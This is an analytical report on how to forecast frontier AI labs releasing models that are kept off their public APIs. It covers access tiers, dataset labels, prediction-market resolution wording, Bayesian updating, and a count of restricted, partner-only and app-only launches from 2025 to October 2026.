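# Forecasting whether a frontier lab will release a model that is not served through its public API

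## What a public API is, and how a model can be released without one

Companies that build AI models usually offer them to software developers through an application programming interface, or API, which lets one program send a request to another and get an answer back. The developers of the most capable models are known as frontier labs, which in this report means OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Sometimes a frontier lab releases a model without making it available to developers generally through its API. It may limit access to organisations it has vetted, or offer the model only in a chat app. Such releases became common in 2026, and forecasters now try to estimate the probability of the next one. To do this, they need to define clearly what counts as a case and combine the record of past cases with new evidence.

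A public API lets any paying developer who accepts the standard terms call a model. OpenAI launched its first API in June 2020 as a private beta, admitting only approved customers and reviewing each application before it went live (OpenAI, 2020). A developer sent in a piece of text and received the model's continuation, while the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, stayed on OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI could therefore cut off anyone who misused the model, which was one of its reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. The API became public in November 2021, when OpenAI dropped the waitlist and let developers in supported countries sign up and start at once (OpenAI, 2021).

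Each model on a public API has an identifier, which the developer puts in the request, and a price per token (a fragment of text). For example, Anthropic's *Models overview* lists Claude Fable 5.2 with the identifier claude-fable-5-2 and prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

### From training to general availability

After training, the lab's own staff are normally the first to use a model. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, list the groups a developer might then give access to: governments and their AI safety institutes, trusted auditors and industry partners, researchers, and finally the general public. Access tends to spread in roughly that order, though labs sometimes skip groups.

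Outside testing of unreleased models is mostly not public. Labs increasingly rely on external evaluators, who often get limited access and little time, to look for dangerous capabilities before deployment, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Evaluators may also keep their observations private. In the online discussion *Model access for third parties*, someone who develops evaluation methods guessed that their organisation would hold back a public complaint about an unannounced model until its release. A lab can also test a model publicly without identifying it. LMSYS, the group behind a popular site for comparing chatbots, let companies put unreleased models before its users anonymously, under a policy that Willison (2024) quoted.

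The lab then announces the model, usually with a system card, the document in which it reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some models reach general availability the same day, meaning any ordinary customer can use them without individual approval. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Fortune covered the release in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). Other models go first into a limited preview, where the lab picks the users. The time between first use inside the lab and general availability is called the deployment lag.

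A model can stop at any of these points. The lab may never announce it, may announce it but not ship it, or may leave it in preview until a successor replaces it, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. Customers can also lose access to a model after its release, as they temporarily did with Fable 5, which was already generally available. Access has since been restored, according to a notice at the top of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

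The best-known early case of a partial release is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Citing fears of malicious use, the company withheld the full model of 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights) and published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave no date for releasing the rest and said only that the company would discuss the strategy again in six months. Some researchers thought this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, as MIT Technology Review recalled that summer. OpenAI first used the phrase "staged release" in May, when it published a second size and shared the two larger ones with partners. In August it released the third size, of 774 million parameters, while four research organisations studied the full model. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* gave a plan to publish the full model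 within "a few months". The company released it, including the weights, in November, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". A forecaster who took the February refusal as final would have been wrong within nine months. GPT-2 is an imperfect precedent for this question, however, because OpenAI had no API in 2019.

### The kinds of release without a public API

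Under restricted access, the lab vets everyone who gets the model, even if they then connect through an API. For example, security teams and life scientists apply to verification programmes to use Claude Mythos 5.2, and those approved pay from $8 per million input tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public pays the same price for Fable 5.2.

A partner-only release is a stricter form of the same thing, in which the lab names or invites a short list of organisations. In *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, OpenAI ruled out any public application or waitlist for the first preview of GPT-5.6 Sol. The boundary between the two can shift for a single model. One version of Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.1* is labelled "Invite only", while another is labelled "Verification required" and directs organisations to the programmes where they can apply. The list is not always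 very short. Project Glasswing, the partner programme through which Anthropic offered Mythos 5, added approximately 150 organisations in a single expansion.

An app-only release puts the model in the lab's own product, such as a chat app or coding tool, with no API access. Meta's Muse Spark came close to this in April 2026. Anyone could use it free on meta.ai and in the Meta AI app, but only selected partners got a preview of the API, as *Life After Llama* reported at the time. The model was therefore generally available without a public API, though a strict reader might not call it app-only because of the partner preview. Muse Spark 1.1 followed about three months later, on 9 July, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, called it the first Spark model to offer an API.

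Only the lab's staff can use an internal-only model, and outsiders hear about few of these models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2, describes an early example from outside the frontier labs, in which the company Hugging Face decided not to release some of its internal language models.

A lab can publish a model's weights without offering an API for it, leaving users to find their own hardware or pay another company to host it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at reduced numerical precision takes at least eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, ran on their developers' machines, and customers paid by the token. Read literally, a question about models "not served through the lab's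 public API" includes an open-weight model that the lab does not host, but most people who ask it probably have in mind a model that the public cannot get.

Forecasters also have to decide what counts as one model. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, with safeguards on the Fable version that block or limit its work in risky areas. Someone who counts named products will record Mythos 5.2 as a restricted release, while someone who counts sets of weights may say that the public API already serves it with safeguards. Both readings are defensible, and because Anthropic has launched several such pairs, the choice can substantially change a count of recent cases.

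### Epoch AI's labels

Forecasters can look for past cases in a dataset that the research organisation Epoch AI updates daily and documents in *Data on AI Models* (2025). One field records how the public can access each model. Epoch AI uses "API access" for models that people can use only through an API, or through both an API and a hosted service; "Hosted access (no API)" for models they can use only through a hosted service; and "Unreleased" for models the public can't use at all. Three more labels cover models with downloadable weights under different terms of use.

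| Kind of release | Nearest Epoch label | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Generally available on the public API | API access | Good fit |
| App-only | Hosted access (no API) | Leaves out any API preview for partners |
| Restricted or partner-only | Unreleased, or arguably API access | Neither label separates these models from the rest |
| Internal-only | Unreleased | Only models that outsiders have heard of can have a record |
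| Downloadable weights, no API from the lab | One of the three open-weights labels | Same label whether or not the lab also runs an API |

The third row is the difficult one for forecasters. Claude Mythos 5 has an API identifier and a price, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, yet Anthropic states that it "is not generally available". "Unreleased" seems a better label for it than "API access", because Epoch AI defines its labels by what the public can do. LMSYS similarly called a model unreleased if it had neither open weights nor a public API or service. But that label groups a product that has paying customers with research models that no outsider has ever used. Neither label lets anyone isolate the restricted releases with a filter, so somebody has to check them by hand.

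Other, less important gaps can still mislead. Nearly a quarter of the records have no accessibility label. The date field may hold the date of publication, announcement or release, and these can differ for a model in limited preview. Epoch AI's web pages for individual models also use broader wording. For example, *GPT-3 Medium* uses "Non-open weights", which would cover every kind of release in the table except the last.

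### Base rates and Bayes' rule

A reference class is a set of past cases similar to the present one, and the base rate is how often the event happened in that set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that frontier labs have launched 20 flagship models and that 4 of them were not available through the public API at launch. The base rate is 4 in 20, or 20%. Odds compare the cases where the event happened with the cases where it didn't, so the odds here are 4 to 16, or 1 to 4.

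Now some evidence arrives. Before launch, the lab warns that its new model is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Suppose that labs gave a warning like this before 3 of the 4 limited launches (75%) and before 4 of the 16 ordinary ones (25%). The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not, here 75% divided by 25%, which is 3. Bayes' rule in odds form combines the two numbers:

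posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 3 = 3/4

Odds of 3 to 4 are a probability of 3/(3 + 4), about 43%. In this toy case a direct count gives the same answer, since 3 of the 7 launches that followed a warning were limited. Forecasters rarely have such a complete record. They have to estimate the likelihood ratio partly by judgement, and then they need the formula to get from the base rate to the answer.

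The absence of a warning is also evidence. One of the 4 limited launches and 12 of the 16 ordinary ones came without a warning, so the likelihood ratio is 25% divided by 75%, or one third. That lowers the odds of a limited launch to 1 to 12, a probability of about 8%.

A forecaster can multiply by a second signal's likelihood ratio in the same way, provided that the signal adds information to the first. A newspaper story that repeats the lab's warning adds almost nothing, because once the warning is out, the story is about equally likely whether or not the launch is limited, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The reference class needs at least as much care as the signals. If all 4 limited launches were among the latest 8, a forecaster who counts only those 8 starts from even odds, and a likelihood ratio of 3 gives 75% instead of 43%.

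## Writing a question that can be resolved

Before counting past cases, a forecaster needs a rule for what counts as one. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to a select group of cybersecurity defenders in late October 2026 and opened it to paying developers on 10 November, as Keverenge reported in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026). Whether this counts as a release without a public API depends on whether someone checks on launch day or a month later. The resolution criteria, the rules for answering a forecasting question yes or no, have to settle this in advance. Traders on Polymarket (real money) and Manifold (play money) have already argued over similar rules.

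### Which labs, and what counts as a new model

Manifold's *Which months will Google OR OpenAI OR Anthropic release a new LLM* covers three companies. Manifold's *A publicly available, general purpose LLM from a major AI lab*, a question about robotics, covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Its author promised not to change the list, which is useful because a newcomer can become a major lab while a question is open.

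The probability also depends on how many labs the question lists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each lab independently has a 10% chance of a qualifying release this quarter. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, with three labs and 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, with five. Actual releases aren't independent, because labs react to each other and to the same governments, but a forecaster still can't reuse one list's probability for another.

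For the monthly question, a new model is a newly named model or variant with its own identifier in the company's catalogue. Routine snapshots (updated copies of an existing model) and pure renamings don't count. The rule in Manifold's *Which AI lab releases an LLM in October?* is much looser. It counts a renaming in the API and anything users can pick from a menu as a distinct model, and its example is a dated version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI changed the model behind its "chat-latest" identifier three times between late May and early August 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026), and a rule that counted every snapshot would treat those changes as three releases.

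Excluding models by purpose is risky. The monthly question leaves out specialised coding models such as OpenAI's Codex line, but in a question about missing APIs, that exclusion would remove some of the most relevant cases. The robotics question's author excluded GPT-5.3-Codex as a Codex-specific model, citing "its exclusive availability within Codex". OpenAI added the model to its API on 24 February 2026, 19 days after launch, so this reason stopped being true ten months before the question's deadline. OpenAI had also marketed the model more broadly from the start, for "the full spectrum of professional work on a computer" (*Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex*, 2026).

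Some products may not be models. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* describes Deep Think as a "specialized reasoning mode". According to 9to5Google (2025), when it launched in December 2025, subscribers chose "Thinking" in the list of models and then switched on Deep Think from the Tools menu. Deep Think could satisfy the October rule, but it would probably fail a rule that requires a separate model identifier.

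### One model with two sets of safeguards

A question has to specify whether a pair of Fable and Mythos models from Anthropic counts as one release or two. Anthropic launched the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. It says Fable 5 came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect risky requests and hand them to an older model, while Mythos 5 had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

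The case for counting Fable and Mythos as one model is that most users would hardly notice the difference. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never fell back to the older model, and in those sessions Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos. Anthropic's catalogue later listed Mythos 5.1 as "Claude Fable 5.1 for Project Glasswing participants". Polymarket also treated the names as interchangeable in *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?*, which said Fable 5 was "also known as" Claude Mythos and that a public model under either name would qualify.

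However, Polymarket ran a separate question on Mythos 5 alone, which only makes sense if Mythos 5 is a different product from Fable 5, the public version. Anthropic gives each model its own API identifier and access terms. Fable 5 also lacks the abilities that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5, so a security team without approval for Mythos 5 can't buy them. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, which did not include attempts to get round the safeguards, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress.

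Outsiders can't inspect the weights, so a resolution rule based on them depends on what the lab says. Anthropic has been open about its pairs of models, but other labs' catalogues are harder to interpret. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list Gemini 4 Argon beside "Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive". The name suggests the same model with looser safeguards but doesn't prove it. OpenAI requires separate approval for GPT-5.6 Cyber and calls it "purpose-trained", which suggests different weights.

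Counting sets of safeguards doesn't work well either. Anthropic planned to give some biologists a third version, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones on. In the launch post, Anthropic calls this version Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another.

Polymarket later tried defining the model by class. Orrery's *Next Mythos-Class Model released by September 9, 2026?* reproduces the rules, under which any model the public can use qualifies if its official name includes "Mythos" or Anthropic describes it as "Mythos-class". A Fable model can therefore qualify if Anthropic calls it Mythos-class, as it did with Fable 5. This avoids arguments about names, but makes the outcome depend on how the lab markets the model.

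I think names are the best basis for the main question because anyone can check them, but using them has a drawback that the recommended wording below has to address.

### What counts as a release

Polymarket opened *Claude Mythos released by…?* after a leak revealed the model in March 2026. The question would resolve to yes only if Anthropic made the model available to the general public. An open beta or an "open rolling waitlist" counted, but a closed beta or any other private access did not. A version name on Anthropic's website did not count unless the public could use the model.

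Manifold's monthly question also requires public availability, in either an app or an API, and it excludes previews that need individual approval. Manifold's and Polymarket's rules can lead to different resolutions when anyone may join a waitlist but the lab approves each person. Google's API programme for Deep Think is close to this. Any scientist, engineer or enterprise could express interest, but Google gave access only to "select" applicants. A Polymarket trader could argue that the form was an open waitlist, although the selection makes private access the better reading.

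Neither definition suits a question about restricted models. Polymarket's does not count a partner-only model as released, so the question could never resolve yes on the cases it was meant to catch. Under Manifold's, only app-only releases would qualify. Polymarket's question about restoring Mythos 5 after its suspension, reproduced in Orrery's *Will Claude Mythos 5 be restored for US customers by July 17?*, used a better threshold, under which restored access for a single US partner or client was enough.

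### What "not served" means

Partners often call a restricted model through the same API that the public uses for other models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, participants could call Mythos Preview through the Claude API and three cloud platforms, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a public documentation page, gives the model's identifier and endpoint (the address to which programs send requests). During the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI also published identifiers and prices for models that only invited organisations could call. A question that asks whether the API serves a model, without the word "public", would be resolved incorrectly in all these cases.

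A listing can also mislead by including models that the API does not serve. OpenAI's changelog has an entry for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models, but OpenAI says elsewhere that its API does not serve them. In the forum thread *Gpt-oss model availability as APIs*, a developer who had thought OpenAI's platform was only for APIs asked why the related gpt-oss models appeared there.

Manifold's *Will OpenAI, Anthropic or Google cut API access to their text models* sets a much lower bar for the labs. A lab meets it by serving a mid-tier model from the current generation, or the best ordinary model from the previous one, through its API. Labs needn't offer multi-agent systems, which run several copies of a model on one problem, or "Pro" equivalents. One trader asked what would happen if Anthropic put a future Opus 5 only in its web app while Sonnet 5 went to both the app and the API,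 and the question's creator replied that this would not count as cutting access. This rule suits a question about whether labs will abandon their API business, but it would miss nearly every release discussed here. The exemption for Pro models made no difference for GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI added to its API on the same days as the ordinary versions. Deep Think is a clearer example of a product that the exemption lets a lab keep in its app.

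### How long the absence must last

Some models are missing from the API only because the lab releases them in its own products first. At launch, paying ChatGPT users could get GPT-5.3-Codex only in OpenAI's Codex products, and OpenAI promised API access "soon", according to heise online's *GPT-5.3-Codex*. API access followed 19 days after launch. A week after launching GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI released a smaller, faster model in Codex and gave a few design partners API access. OpenAI promised wider access "over the coming weeks" in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026), but the changelog shows no API release of the model by early August, almost six months later. Because such similar promises had different outcomes, a fixed waiting period is a better guide than the lab's wording.

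A question about whether a lab will "never" serve a model is harder to resolve, because nobody can confirm that it never will until the lab retires the model. Labs can also reverse a refusal within months, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Mythos Preview is an unusually clear case because Anthropic said it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", in a statement quoted by WaveSpeedAI, and later replaced the model.

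Models can also become unavailable after launch. Under Manifold's monthly rule, a model that a company pulls still counts if it was available for at least 24 hours and the company's official pages documented it. Fable 5 qualifies because the public had access from 9 June until the suspension on 12 June. Without such a clause, a resolver who checked the API during the suspension could wrongly record that Anthropic had never offered Fable 5 to the public.

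### Who decides, and what can go wrong

Polymarket resolves these questions mainly from the lab's official information, supplemented by a consensus of credible reporting. If the evidence is ambiguous, holders of a digital token called UMA settle the outcome. Manifold's monthly question relies on company pages and leans towards no in unclear cases, and its author decides which cases are unclear. On the October question, Manifold's staff decide.

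Rule texts can contain mistakes. Polymarket's text on restoring Mythos 5 states that Anthropic released it to Glasswing partners in April 2026. The model released in April was Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June. The mistake probably made no difference to traders, because the outcome depended on restored access. But a researcher who took release dates from market descriptions would date Mythos 5 two months too early and might leave out Mythos Preview. Orrery, a site that tracks these markets, used automatic extraction that listed the US government as the primary source for the outcome, with "high" confidence, although the rule printed on the same page names Anthropic.

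Manifold's question on cutting API access went wrong in a similar way. The author had explained that keeping old Sonnet models on the API while leaving out the new ones would count as cutting access. An automatic summary, posted with the rules on 4 April 2026, reversed this, so that removing old models while keeping Sonnet 5 would count. Labs routinely retire old models, so under the summary an ordinary retirement could have resolved the question to yes. A trader pointed out the mistake in the comments. Bettors can catch such errors by reading the author's own words as well as the summary.

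Official pages also change. The help article about the GPT-5.6 preview had only a relative date, "Updated: 8 days ago", and OpenAI later replaced it with *GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT*, which doesn't mention the invitation-only terms. A dated announcement is better evidence. Google posted Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026), for example, on the day it opened the model to developers. Resolvers should save a copy of either kind of page.

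### Four wordings and six releases

The table applies four possible wordings to six releases. "Yes" means the release would make the question resolve yes. Under the last wording, a release counts if the lab kept its strongest known model off the public API at launch.

| Release | API history | No API on day one | None after 30 days | None ever | Strongest known model withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
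| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Glasswing participants only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 public at once; Mythos 5 for approved customers | One model: no. Two: yes | One model: no. Two: yes | One model: no. Two: yes so far | One model: no. Two: yes for cybersecurity |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | Invited organisations, then public on 9 July | Yes | Probably no | No | Yes |
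| GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | Public on 24 February | Yes | No | No | Arguable |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, 4 December 2025 | None until 12 February 2026, then selected applicants | Yes | Yes | Yes so far | Arguable |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Never on OpenAI's API; other companies host it | Yes | Yes | Yes so far | No |

GPT-5.6 Sol is marked "probably" because OpenAI announced the preview with a plan for general availability "in the coming weeks". The 30-day answer would be yes only if the preview had begun before 9 June. For Deep Think, the February date comes from TestingCatalog, and 70 days passed before any outside developer could use the API.

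If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 count as one model, the answer is yes for five of the six rows on day one and for three after 30 days. If they count as two, those numbers rise to six and four. The 30-day and "ever" columns agree for every row in this small set, but they can differ. Meta's Muse Spark went about three months without a public API before its successor got one, and a lab could add a model to its public API after a similar delay.

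The question in the last column is the most interesting and the hardest to resolve. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol are easy cases because each lab called its model its most capable. GPT-5.3-Codex is harder because OpenAI called it its most capable model for coding, and Deep Think is harder because it may be a way of running a model that developers already had. Someone would have to choose benchmarks for judging which model is strongest, and labs might not publish the results.

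### A recommended wording

One question that can be resolved is "Between [start date] and [end date], will OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI release a new model that is not on its public API within 30 days?" A new model is a text-generating model that the lab announces under a new name. Two names count as two models even if the weights are the same, but snapshots, renamings, modes of an existing model and models with downloadable weights do not count. A model is released when the lab announces that at least one outside customer or partner can use it for their own work, not only for testing, and the 30 days start when that access starts. A model is on the public API if any paying developer who accepts the standard terms can call it without individual approval, through the lab's API or a cloud platform that sells it with the lab's agreement. Once developers have had this access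 for 24 hours, the model counts as served, even if the lab later withdraws it. A named person resolves the question from the lab's dated announcements and API documentation, saved on day 30. If these conflict, a test request from an ordinary developer account decides. If the answer is still unclear, the release does not count.

Under this wording, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 would each resolve the question as yes. GPT-5.3-Codex, Deep Think and gpt-oss-120b would not, and GPT-5.6 Sol probably wouldn't.

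The fixed list of labs avoids disputes about which labs are at the frontier. Counting models by name makes the question checkable, but it also makes a yes very likely whenever Anthropic updates Fable. Anthropic repeated the pairing with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026), and again with version 5.2. I would therefore ask a second question with one sentence changed: "Versions that the lab describes as the same underlying model count as one, and one version on the public API is enough." The second question better measures whether labs are keeping whole models from the public.

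Excluding modes leaves out Deep Think, which some forecasters will care about. They could ask about it by name, which is easier than defining a mode. Excluding models with downloadable weights leaves out models like gpt-oss, which anyone can get from another host. For example, Weights & Biases' *GPT OSS models on W&B Inference* lists the smaller gpt-oss model at $0.05 per million input tokens.

One customer is enough to count as a release because partner lists can start very small. The question has to exclude testing, since labs routinely let outsiders test models before launch. Cloud platforms count as public access because a developer who can buy the model on Amazon Bedrock isn't shut out in practice.

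The 30-day limit is partly arbitrary. It excludes the two-week preview of Gemini 4 Carbon but counts longer absences from the API, such as Codex-Spark's. With a 14-day limit, GPT-5.3-Codex would count as a yes. Whatever the limit, the question has to stay open that long after its end date, because a lab may release a model on the last day.

The rule for unclear cases slightly lowers the probability of a yes, and forecasters should allow for that. It's still better than leaving the burden of proof open, because labs usually announce restricted releases publicly, and anyone who claims there was one should be able to produce the announcement.

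## Counting past releases to get a base rate

No published dataset lists the relevant releases. Two datasets help with the total number of models, but a forecaster has to find the cases in the labs' release notes and in news coverage of launches. The base rate depends heavily on which months the forecaster counts. Under the wording recommended above, the chance of at least one case in three months is 55% based on the record up to March 2026 and 97% based on the record from April to October.

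### What the published datasets offer

Epoch AI's documentation covers 3,731 models, of which 850 (23%) have no accessibility label. To count releases, a forecaster would download the database, keep the records from the five labs, and group them by label and year. The unlabelled records leave a wide range of possible results. In a hypothetical case where 10% of a lab's records are labelled "Unreleased" and 23% have no label, the true share of unreleased models could be anywhere from 10% to 33%.

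The database also tends to miss restricted versions. When a family has several related models, Epoch AI prefers the one that used the most training compute, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could easily end up as one record. Epoch AI aims to add prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones, probably including a model sold only to approved biologists, can take months. Filtering by organisation is also safer than filtering by the "frontier" flag, because the documentation defines a frontier model as one of the top five by training compute at its release, while Epoch AI's main data page uses the top ten.

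Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) groups Epoch AI's notable models by access type. Of the 95 models from 2025, 45 (47%) had API access, the most common type. The other 53% were not all withheld, since the second most common type was open weights with no restrictions on use. The access figures cover all developers together. The five labs account for 46 of that year's notable models: 19 from OpenAI, 12 from Google, 7 from Anthropic, 5 from xAI and 3 from Meta.

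The AI Index figures are a reasonable check on how many models the labs release, but they don't show what share stayed off the public API. The AI Index inherits Epoch AI's "Unreleased" label, which doesn't separate partner-only products from research models. It also uses a snapshot of the database from 12 February 2026, about two months before Claude Mythos Preview.

### The inclusion rule

The count below follows the recommended wording, including its exclusions. A case is a new text-generating model that outside customers or partners can use for their own work but is still not on the public API after 30 days.

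For counting, the rule needs a few additions:

- The unit is a launch, meaning a day on which a lab first offers one or more new models. A same-day family is one launch, and the launch is a case if any model in it qualifies.
- A model that customers get only as the unnamed or unselectable engine of a task-specific agent doesn't count.
- A gap of a day or two before API access doesn't count as an absence.
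- The count stops at 31 October 2026, because many later releases haven't yet had their 30 days.

Some of these choices affect the count. GPT-5 Pro counts as a mode here because OpenAI describes it as a version of GPT-5 that uses more compute, although it reached the API on 6 October 2025, 60 days after ChatGPT subscribers got it. Including video models would add Google's Veo 3, which took about two months to reach the API in 2025. The rule for agents excludes the model behind Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, and codex-1, the model behind its first Codex agent. Including those two would noticeably raise the 2025 count, as discussed below.

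SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* (2026) for the xAI API include a harder case, Grok 4.7 Fast, which is available only in the coding tools Cursor and Grok Build, not on the public API. It has its own name, but SpaceXSI calls it the same model as Grok 4.7 at twice the standard token rates. It is best treated as a faster mode of Grok 4.7, much like the speed tiers that OpenAI sells without new model names.

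### The releases

The API dates come mostly from OpenAI's changelog, Google's Gemini API changelog (2026), and SpaceXSI's notes. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) give launch dates. An API log usually shows when developers got a model, not when app users did, so the date of an earlier app release has to come from launch announcements and coverage. For example, GPT-5.2-Codex was available only in the Codex environment before it reached the API, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.2 Codex to developers through the Responses API*.

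The table lists every launch found in which a model was missing from the public API on day one, including launches that failed the 30-day test.

| First offered | Lab | Model | Kind | Days until public API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Feb 2025 | xAI | Grok 3 | App-only | 45 |
| 5 Jun 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Gov | Restricted | None |
| 15 Sep 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5-Codex | App-only | 8 |
| 17 Nov 2025 | xAI | Grok 4.1 | App-only | None listed |
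| 19 Nov 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | App-only | 15 |
| 18 Dec 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2-Codex | App-only | 27 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | App-only | 19 |
| 12 Feb 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | App, plus API for partners | None listed |
| Feb 2026 | xAI | Grok 4.20 | App-only | About 21 |
| 7 Apr 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Partner-only | None |
| 8 Apr 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark | App, plus API for partners | None |
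| 9 Jun 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Restricted | None |
| Mid-2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Partner-only | Probably under 30 |
| 7 Aug 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Cyber | Restricted | None listed |
| 1 Sep 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Restricted | None |
| By 8 Sep 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-Rosalind | Restricted | None listed |
| Mid-Oct 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive | Restricted | None listed |
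| Late Oct 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | Restricted | About 14 |
| 30 Oct 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Rosalind | Restricted | None listed |
| 5 Nov 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | Restricted | Too recent to count |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Restricted | Too recent to count |

Up to the end of October, 19 launches had a model missing from the public API on day one, and 12 of them pass the 30-day test. Of those 12, OpenAI and Anthropic have four each, xAI has two, and Google and Meta have one each. One of OpenAI's four is GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which still had no entry in the changelog on 5 November, almost nine months after launch.

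Searching the logs for "generally available" is an unreliable way to find cases, because the phrase can also describe restricted models. OpenAI's changelog describes GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, as "generally available through the trusted-access program", which means approved organisations can get it. Google Cloud used the same phrase for AlphaFold 3, a protein model that only approved users may use for commercial research. Allowlists can also end quietly, as on 17 November 2026, when Google Cloud opened AlphaGenome, another biology model, to any project without an access request. Neither AlphaFold 3 nor AlphaGenome generates text, but a text model could appear in the logs in the same way.

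The same sources, plus launch coverage where they have gaps, give about 70 launches over the 22 months: 27 from OpenAI, 16 each from Anthropic and Google, 9 from xAI and 2 from Meta. This total is probably a little low, since SpaceXSI's notes, for instance, omit Grok 4 Fast, which came out in September 2025. Five more ordinary launches would lower the estimated share for the whole period only from 18% to 17%, so errors in this total matter less than errors in the list of cases.

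### Two formulas

The rule of succession estimates the probability that the next launch will be a case. It assumes that the forecaster starts with no idea of the true share and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After k cases in n launches, the average of the updated distribution is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the same as adding one imaginary case and one imaginary ordinary launch to the record, so the estimate can never be 0% or 100%. That is sensible for short records. For the whole period, k is 12 and n is 70, so the estimate is 13/72, or 18%.

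Most forecasting questions are about a period of time instead of a single launch. For these, let λ be the average number of cases per month. Divide the next t months into N short slices, so that each slice has a probability of about λt/N of containing a case. The probability that all the slices are empty is (1 − λt/N)^N, and as the slices get shorter this approaches exp(−λt). The probability of at least one case is what remains:

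1 − exp(−λt)

With 12 cases in 22 months, the monthly rate λ is 0.55. The probability of at least one case in three months is 1 − exp(−1.64), or 81%.

| Period | Launches | Cases | Next launch | Within one month | Within three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 to Oct 2026 | 70 | 12 | 18% | 42% | 81% |
| Jan 2025 to Mar 2026 | 41 | 4 | 12% | 23% | 55% |
| Apr to Oct 2026 | 29 | 8 | 29% | 68% | 97% |
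| May to Oct 2026 | 25 | 6 | 26% | 63% | 95% |

The constant-rate formula assumes that cases arrive independently, which they clearly don't, but it still fits the record fairly well. At least one case began in 9 of the 22 months (41%), compared with a predicted 42%. Since April, at least one began in 5 of 7 months (71%), compared with a predicted 68%. Clustering would matter more for a question about the number of cases than for one that needs only a single case.

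But with only eight cases, the 95% interval for the rate since April is wide, from about 0.5 to 2.3 cases a month. At those rates, the probability of at least one case is between 39% and 89% over one month, and between 77% and almost 100% over three. Reporting 97% as a precise estimate would therefore be overconfident.

### Choosing a period after practice has changed

Restricted releases seem to have become more common in April 2026, when Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to partners. Before April, 4 of 41 launches were restricted, compared with 8 of 29 after. These counts support an increase, but not overwhelmingly. If the chance per launch had stayed the same throughout, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 5% of the time. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because April was chosen as the dividing point due to a notable event that month.

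Adding the models behind Operator and Codex would further weaken the evidence for a change, because the earlier period would then have 6 cases instead of 4. Operator's model took 47 days to reach developers, and Codex's never did. The kind of release is better evidence of a change. Three of the four earlier models were available to anyone in an app, while seven of the eight since April went only to customers the lab had invited or approved.

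Starting the recent period in April also biases the rate upwards, because the first two cases fall in its first eight days. Starting in May avoids this and lowers the rate from 1.14 cases a month to exactly 1, which reduces the three-month probability from 97% to 95%. The difference is small, but the May start is easier to defend for the recommended question.

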